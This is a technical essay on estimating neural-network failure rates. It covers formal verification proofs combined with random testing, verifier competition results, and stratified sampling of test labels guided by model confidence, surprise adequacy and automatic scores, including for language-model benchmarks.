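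The improvement depends on moving the tests out of A. If the tester proves A but still spreads 200 tests over the whole domain, only about 80 fall outside A. The bound is then 0.0147, hardly better than without the proof.

A proof also makes the estimate more precise when some tests fail. With A proved and 200 random tests in the rest of the domain, the standard error in the main version is 0.0038 instead of 0.0061. When failures are rare, proportional allocation has little effect on precision, but a proof still helps because the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to 1 − W. For 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million, Hamlet and Taylor's 4.6 million tests would fall to 460,000 if W were 0.9 and to 4,600 if W were 0.999.

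### Wrong weights and wrong labels

If the tester overestimates W, the bound comes out too low by the error in W times 1 − α^(1/n). If W is 0.60 and the tester estimates 0.63, the bound is 0.0055, slightly below the correct 0.0059. The error matters more when almost everything seems to be verified. If W is 0.99 and the tester estimates 0.999, the bound is a tenth of what it should be.

A tester with a record of real inputs can avoid estimating W. Suppose the tester draws 500 recorded inputs at random. The proof serves as the oracle for the roughly 60% that fall in cell A, so these count as passed tests, and a person has to check only the other 200 or so. If none of those fails, the ordinary bound for 500 random tests, 0.0060, applies.

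Wrong labels are a bigger problem. If the true label differs from the proved one for inputs with a total operational weight of E, the network fails on all of them, and the bound becomes

(1 − W)(1 − α^(1/n)) + E

If this happens for only 1% of the inputs in cell A, E is 0.006 and the bound doubles to 0.012. More tests outside A cannot reduce E.

The tester could check the labels by sampling inputs from the verified cells. But a person would have to label about 3,000 inputs and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the proved label is wrong for fewer than one in 1,000 inputs in those cells. The same 3,000 tests would give the same bound on the network's failure rate there without any proof. A proof therefore reduces the labeling needed only if the tester has another good reason to believe that the true label is constant within each cell.

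### Is a proof worth its cost?

A proof can take much longer than a test. Böhme and Paul's cost limit offers a first idea of when that extra time might be worthwhile. If a systematic test costs c times as much as a random one, random testing is expected to be the first to reach homogeneous groups that together contain a share x of all inputs when

c > 1/(ex − ex²)

The limit rises from about 4.1 at x = 0.9 to 37 at x = 0.99. (Böhme and Paul call x "confidence", but it isn't confidence in the statistical sense.)

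The limit is the point at which random and systematic testing take equal effort to reach x. With k groups of weights p_i, the share of inputs in groups that n random tests have missed is on average Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n. Each term is at most p_i e^(−n p_i), which is largest at p_i = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en). The missed share is therefore at most k/(en), so random testing is expected to reach x within k/(e(1 − x)) tests. The systematic method reaches a new group with every test, so it needs xk tests, which take as much effort as cxk random ones.

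The model assumes that the input space is finite, the same input always gives the same result, c stays constant, and random tests are uniform. With uniform tests, x is a share of volume. If the tests follow the operational profile instead, the same calculation gives a share of operational weight.

Suppose a random test takes ten seconds, mostly because a person has to label the input, and a proof takes another 1,000 seconds. Then c is 101, and random testing is expected to be faster for any x up to about 99.6%.

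This comparison understates the value of proofs because it counts a whole group as covered after one test, even though the tester doesn't know where the group ends. Random testing may therefore reach 99% without anyone knowing, while a proof establishes the network's answer for every input in a known region. Verifiers can also start with the most heavily used cells instead of taking them in random order. But a cell is usually a small piece of a homogeneous group, so covering the group takes many proofs.

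The combined bound allows a more direct comparison. To bring the bound on the failure rate down to b, the tester needs about (1 − W) ln(1/α)/b passed tests. Proving another cell of weight p therefore saves about

p ln(1/α)/b

tests. With 95% confidence and a target of b = 0.001, proving cell A saves about 1,800 tests. Proving one of 62,500 equally likely cells saves only 0.05 of a test, so it isn't worthwhile even if the proof is free, unless the cell already contains a labelled point. For a target of one in a million, the same proof saves 48 tests. Proofs of small cells thus become worthwhile only for very low failure rates, and then the total weight of wrongly labelled inputs has to be below one in a million as well.

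Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid strategy that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when the expected wait for a new group exceeds c. If all the groups are equally large, the switch comes after random testing has reached 1 − 1/c of them, or about 99% for c = 101. In their simulations, the hybrid roughly matched or outperformed the better of the two methods. Running quick random tests first also makes sense in verification, because a failure in a cell with a constant true label shows either that no proof is possible there or that the network is wrong throughout the cell.

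### What current verifiers can prove

An annual competition compares verifiers on standard tasks and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven teams submitted tools the following year. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property. The verifier has to prove that the property holds for all the inputs, or find one that violates it.

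α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 neural network verification competition, calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds, it splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it proved 1,982 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to 1,182 others.

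These counts don't measure the share of inputs a verifier can handle, because the tasks are deliberately difficult. For example, one image benchmark excludes every case that a simple method could prove.

The report's results for six image classifiers, all trained to make verification easier, are more informative. For each of 10,000 test images, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to prove that no small change to the pixels alters the answer. The table shows the results for four of these networks. (TinyImageNet contains small pictures in 200 categories.)

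| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

In these networks, easier proofs seem to come with lower accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Zhao and colleagues assessed classified 91% of test images correctly.

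The 66% in the first row estimates how often the network will classify a new image correctly and a verifier will be able to prove its neighbourhood. Using it as W would be a mistake, because each proof covers the neighbourhood of one test image. A new photograph will almost never fall into one of these neighbourhoods, so their total operational weight is practically zero. In use, nobody has the true label of the new image, so a proof would show only that the answer is stable.

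The share of volume is also negligible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a neighbourhood that extends 2/255 in each direction fills only about 10^−5543 of the input space. But a cell's share of volume can differ greatly from its operational weight. If cell A of the four-cell classifier fills 1% of the input space, a proof for A covers 1% by volume and 60% by weight.

Some other regions in the competition are just as small in everyday terms. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the verifier considers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and draws a box around its reworded versions. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the entire box one label, but the construction doesn't prevent a sentence with a different true label from falling inside.

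Verifiers can cover much more when a network has only a few inputs. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five. Its 186 tasks for them have time limits of about two minutes each, although some of the original verification runs took days. Another benchmark has nine control problems with two to six variables and requires proofs over the entire bounded state space. Its properties are inequalities, so the inputs don't need labels. A successful proof shows that the property holds for every state in that space, though the network may still behave badly in ways the property doesn't cover.

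Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an unfinished tool. The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also model networks in exact arithmetic, while the computers that run the networks round numbers. If a proof is false, failures inside the supposedly verified cell add to the true failure rate, as wrong labels do.

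### Measuring the proved share

*Quantitative verification* measures how much of the input space has a property. Many such methods look for the *preimage* of an output, the set of all inputs that produce it. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that the exact problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The number of splits grows exponentially in the worst case.

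The paper's answer is therefore approximate. With a stated confidence, the region it returns covers a chosen share of the preimage, and at most a small fraction of the region's volume lies outside the preimage. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a similar approach to find unsafe regions while training networks that certify the safety of control systems. It includes a toy example with 95% coverage.

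Neither kind of volume guarantee gives W, because even if only 0.1% of the returned volume is wrong, most user inputs may fall in that part.

Li and colleagues start from a probability distribution over the inputs instead. They sample inputs to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, divide the input space with regression trees, and prove some of the resulting regions safe and others unsafe. They then refine the undecided regions, prioritizing the more probable ones. The total probability of the regions proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the regions proved unsafe is an upper bound. If the distribution is the operational profile and "safe" means correctly labelled, a tester can use the lower bound as W and spend the remaining tests on the undecided regions.

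## Are neural-network errors concentrated enough for a partition to help?

A partition helps only if the network fails more often in some subdomains than in others, and large gains usually require the tester to know which subdomains those are. Researchers study this by treating an already labeled dataset as the inputs from real use. They hide the labels and reveal only those for the few dozen or few hundred inputs that each method selects. Then they compare each method's estimate of the failure rate with the true rate, and repeat the experiment many times.

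Most methods use information from the network itself to predict its likely mistakes. The easiest signal to compute is the network's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer.

### Networks that are confident and wrong

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, divided the 10,000 MNIST test digits into three subdomains by the network's confidence. The 80% with the highest confidence got 20% of the labels, while the next 10% and the lowest 10% got 40% each. The budgets ranged from 35 to 180 labels.

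For three small networks with accuracies of 93% to 99%, the variance of the estimate was 0.38, 0.37 and 0.20 times that of simple random sampling. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the unequal allocation. The most accurate network misclassifies 1.3% of the digits. If all those mistakes were in the least confident subdomain, the variance formula would give a ratio of 0.22 for the unequal allocation, but 0.88 for a proportional one.

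The researchers then swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, for example calling every 8 a 0 and every 0 an 8. Networks trained on these data misclassified about a fifth of the test digits, and the variance under the same allocation rose to 3.3, 3.8 and 2.9 times that of random sampling. If confidence were completely unrelated to the mistakes, the formula would give

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

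so confidence had become roughly useless as a guide. With proportional allocation, a useless guide would have done no harm.

Nearly all the mistakes in this second experiment involved two of the ten digits, so they were highly concentrated. A partition by the network's answer would have put them in two subdomains where the network almost always failed, and proportional allocation would then have removed over 90% of the variance. The tester needs a partition that separates the inputs where errors concentrate, and partitioning by confidence did not do this. Swapped labels are an artificial defect, but Li, Cao and colleagues make the more general point that confidence is least trustworthy when a network fits its new surroundings badly, and the possibility of a bad fit is a main reason for testing it there.

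They therefore preferred a guide taken from the last hidden layer, the internal values from which the network computes its answer. Dividing each neuron's range into 20 intervals creates too many cells to sample, so their method considers each neuron separately and builds a test set whose shares in each interval roughly match those of the whole dataset. Across experiments on digits (including the swapped digits), road scenes and photographs, the variance was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of random sampling.

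Later results for this method were weaker. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo tried it on five image classifiers with 200 labels in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021). Its variance was 0.40 times that of random sampling for one network and between 0.95 and 1.20 times for the other four. They ran each method only 30 times, so a ratio between about a half and two could be due to chance. Still, the results give little support to the claim that the method generally halves the number of labels needed.

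### Finding mistakes and counting them

Guerriero and colleagues wanted a test set that contains many mistakes and also gives an unbiased estimate. Their method, DeepEST, draws about 80% of its tests with a preference for suspicious inputs and the rest at random, then weights each mistake by the inverse of its chance of selection. In one version, suspicion is measured by confidence alone. Another version also uses *distance-based surprise adequacy*, which compares how close the network's internal values for an input are to those for training examples of the predicted class and of other classes.

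The table shows the average results for 200 labels. The last two columns give the variance of the estimate relative to random sampling.

| Images and accuracy | Mistakes found, random | Mistakes found, confidence | Mistakes found, combined | Variance, confidence | Variance, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
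| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

For every network, sampling guided by confidence found the most mistakes but gave a less precise estimate than random sampling. Sampling with the combined guide found fewer mistakes but gave a much better estimate for three of the five networks.

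DeepEST gives inputs that look unsuspicious little more than a fifth of their usual chance of selection, so a mistake on one of them counts nearly five times when it is selected. A few such mistakes are enough to make the estimate vary widely. A guide that made every rare mistake g times as likely to be selected would cut the variance to about 1/g of its value under random sampling. For the first network, the combined guide found 6.3 times as many mistakes as random sampling, which would give a variance ratio of 0.16 if all mistakes benefited equally, compared with the measured ratio of 0.13.

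The first network's ordinary mistakes were concentrated in a small group of inputs. It misclassified 95 of 10,000 digits, and about 45 of those were among the 200 that DeepEST chose by confidence. So 2% of the inputs contained almost half of the mistakes, with a failure rate of about 22% in that group and 0.5% everywhere else.

This partition is very good for finding failures, because a test in the small group is more than 20 times as likely to expose a mistake as a random test. It is only moderately useful for estimating the failure rate. Proportional allocation between the two groups would remove about 10% of the variance, and optimal allocation would remove about 35%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 50 mistakes, which are scattered over 9,800 digits.

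### The guide depends on the purpose

The same researchers ran a larger comparison three years later. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) tested eight methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, using 50 to 800 labels. Some methods divided the inputs into ten subdomains, based on either confidence or a measure of distance from the training data.

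With 200 labels, most methods did not differ significantly from simple random sampling, but DeepEST and one other method did clearly worse. The other method chose a subdomain according to how suspicious its inputs looked, then drew an input from it at random. Its estimate spiked whenever it drew an input that the network got wrong with high confidence. An ordinary stratified method was among the three most precise in 22 of 24 comparisons, but random sampling was among the top three in 12. Again there were only 30 repetitions, so the experiments could easily have missed a saving of a quarter or a third.

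DeepSample also shows that the best measure for finding mistakes is not the best for estimating how many there are. For the image classifiers, confidence found the most mistakes in 243 of 270 configurations but gave the most precise estimate in only 73. Distance-based surprise adequacy gave the most precise estimate in 112, and a related measure of how unusual an input is did so in 85.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, found much the same split in 17 language models fine-tuned to classify program code. Selecting tests by uncertainty exposed failures early, while measures based on internal representations were more robust for estimating accuracy. Other findings from image networks didn't carry over, and results varied a lot between models and tasks.

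### Strata for language models

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reported efficiency gains of up to tenfold over random sampling from grouping images by a model's predicted performance. Under proportional allocation, a tenfold gain is possible only if the model fails on at least 90% of the inputs in some subdomain, so tenfold is probably close to the best case.

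Language models often fail on a large share of benchmark questions, so proportional allocation can help more. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to state its confidence in its answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The model answered 80.5% correctly. They grouped the questions into up to five subdomains by stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels.

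The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with optimal allocation. For 200 random labels, the standard formula gives about 2.8. Proportional allocation therefore needed about a fifth fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. Equal allocation was only as accurate as about 75 random labels, because most answers fell into the high-confidence subdomains and it put too few labels there. The model's stated confidence was often inaccurate as a probability, but that doesn't bias a stratified estimate.

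Equal allocation can still be right when the tester cares about a rare category. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for paragraphs on subjects most paragraphs don't mention, such as wages. In a simulation with ten subdomains and 60 labels in each, the variance of the estimated *recall* (the share of relevant paragraphs the classifier finds) was almost three times smaller than under random sampling.

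A second model can also guide the partition. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They tested the method on four benchmarks with models from the GPT-5.4 and Qwen families. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than under random sampling, and on average the method saved 22.9% of the labels.

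Their cautious allocation multiplies each subdomain's size by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, so no subdomain's sampling rate is more than about 1.7 times another's. When they used the same measure to set a separate selection probability for each question, as in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), they did no better than random sampling. The smaller model was sometimes confident in an answer when the larger one was not, and the weights that correct for unequal selection magnified the effect of these cases.

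### What an overconfident score costs

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the risk of unequal allocation. One of its datasets contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic scorer had estimated the same thing. Liu, Zou and colleagues divided each system's answers into ten subdomains by automatic score and used 250 human labels.

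They compared random sampling, proportional allocation, and an allocation that treated the automatic scores as true probabilities. The table shows the squared error for four of the systems, scaled so that proportional allocation equals 1.

| System | Random sampling | Proportional allocation | Score-based allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-7 | 2.96 | 1 | 0.67 |
| RTR-2 | 2.74 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Post-4 | 2.19 | 1 | 1.09 |
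| RTR + rerank | 1.48 | 1 | 1.51 |

Proportional allocation alone removed about two thirds of the squared error for the first system, far more than in the image experiments, because the automatic scores separated supported from unsupported answers well. For RTR-2, five of the ten subdomains were completely homogeneous. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in them.

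On three other datasets, which record people's preferences between two answers, proportional allocation reduced the squared error by only 7% to 38%.

The score-based allocation improved on the proportional one for 13 of the 19 systems. In the worst case, it raised the squared error by 72%. The highest-scoring subdomain in that case had near-perfect automatic scores, so it got five labels instead of 25, but people rejected 23% of its answers. For the last system in the table, the score-based allocation was slightly worse than not partitioning.

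Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, and making them more moderate reduced it in 20. This suggests that the score-based allocations were generally too extreme.

A small paid pilot can correct the score-based allocation. Liu, Zou and colleagues adjusted it only part of the way towards what the pilot suggested, which improved results for 17 of the 19 systems. But the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A method that kept adapting its choice of what to label beat proportional allocation for only four systems.

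Adding subdomains also stopped helping fairly quickly, at a number far below 62,000 cells. With 100 labels on one preference dataset, 20 subdomains gave a lower error than 40, where 30 of the subdomains got two labels each.

### Does covering a network's neurons expose its failures?

Neural networks can be used to test Hamlet and Taylor's doubts about using coverage to find failures. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. The 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. The paper recommended neuron coverage as a better measure of how thorough testing is than the share of code lines executed, because all inputs run much the same code.

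Researchers soon proposed finer criteria. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several, including one that divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. As with statement coverage, the resulting groups of inputs overlap, because every input sets a value for every neuron.

The evidence for a link between neuron coverage and failures is mostly negative. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified programs that generate misleading inputs to make them also increase neuron coverage. The test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to give a smaller range of answers. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion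 in its title. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends this work to language models.

Li, Cao and colleagues explain that maximizing coverage amounts to assuming that all combinations of neuron outputs are equally likely, and so to spreading the tests evenly over them, which classical theory calls equal allocation. Their own method uses similar intervals but follows the proportions in the data, so it is closer to proportional allocation. Equal allocation puts extra tests in rare regions, but a neuron's output range gives little reason to expect more failures there.

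*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) is at least one exception. It found that test sets covering more "critical pathways" had higher failure rates in all the models tested. But the method looks for these pathways by linking neuron activity to failed tests, so it is closer to Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing than to ordinary coverage. Its success supports their view.

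Most of this work judges coverage by artificially altered inputs. It says less about failures on the inputs that users actually send.

### Small cells or a few large subdomains?

Mistakes near the boundary between two classes are the easiest to predict. On MNIST, Guerriero and colleagues found in 2021 that failures were very rare at confidences above 0.7 and that the failure rate rose sharply for the digits farthest from the training examples. On CIFAR-10, distance hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, the network often failed even when it was confident. Confidence and distance therefore predicted mistakes less well on the harder datasets, though there were still plenty of mistakes to find.

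A few large subdomains work well when mistakes fall into groups the tester can recognise by low confidence, a poor automatic score or the answer itself, as with the swapped digits. Inputs in the same group don't have to be close together in the input space. Two blurred photographs of different animals may both belong to the low-confidence subdomain, although a grid would put them in unrelated cells.

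Small cells help when mistakes are thinly spread through regions where the network is otherwise right. Suppose a network fails on 1% of inputs and the tester has 200 labels, each of which can be used for 1,000 tests in the cell around it. If the network fails on 1% of the inputs in every cell, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is only 0.0002, compared with 0.007 for 200 random tests. But if it fails on every input in 1% of the cells and on none elsewhere, the standard error stays at 0.007, because all 1,000 tests in a cell give the same result.

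Image classifiers seem to have both kinds of mistake. In the verification competition's first CIFAR-10 example, the network misclassified 16.5% of the test images. It classified about another 11% correctly, but a small change to the pixels could make it fail. If users' images vary roughly at random, those 11% probably contribute little to the failure rate, because such failures usually occupy a small part of each neighbourhood. Most failures in use would then come from images that the network gets wrong without alteration, and a tester can find those only by labelling them.

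For estimating a failure rate, a few subdomains based on confidence or a similar signal, with nearly proportional allocation, seem better than a fine grid. But nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that fail on at least 1% of inputs. If a network fails once in 100,000 inputs, a pilot sample of a few hundred labeled inputs will almost certainly contain no failures, so the tester can't check whether low confidence still predicts them.
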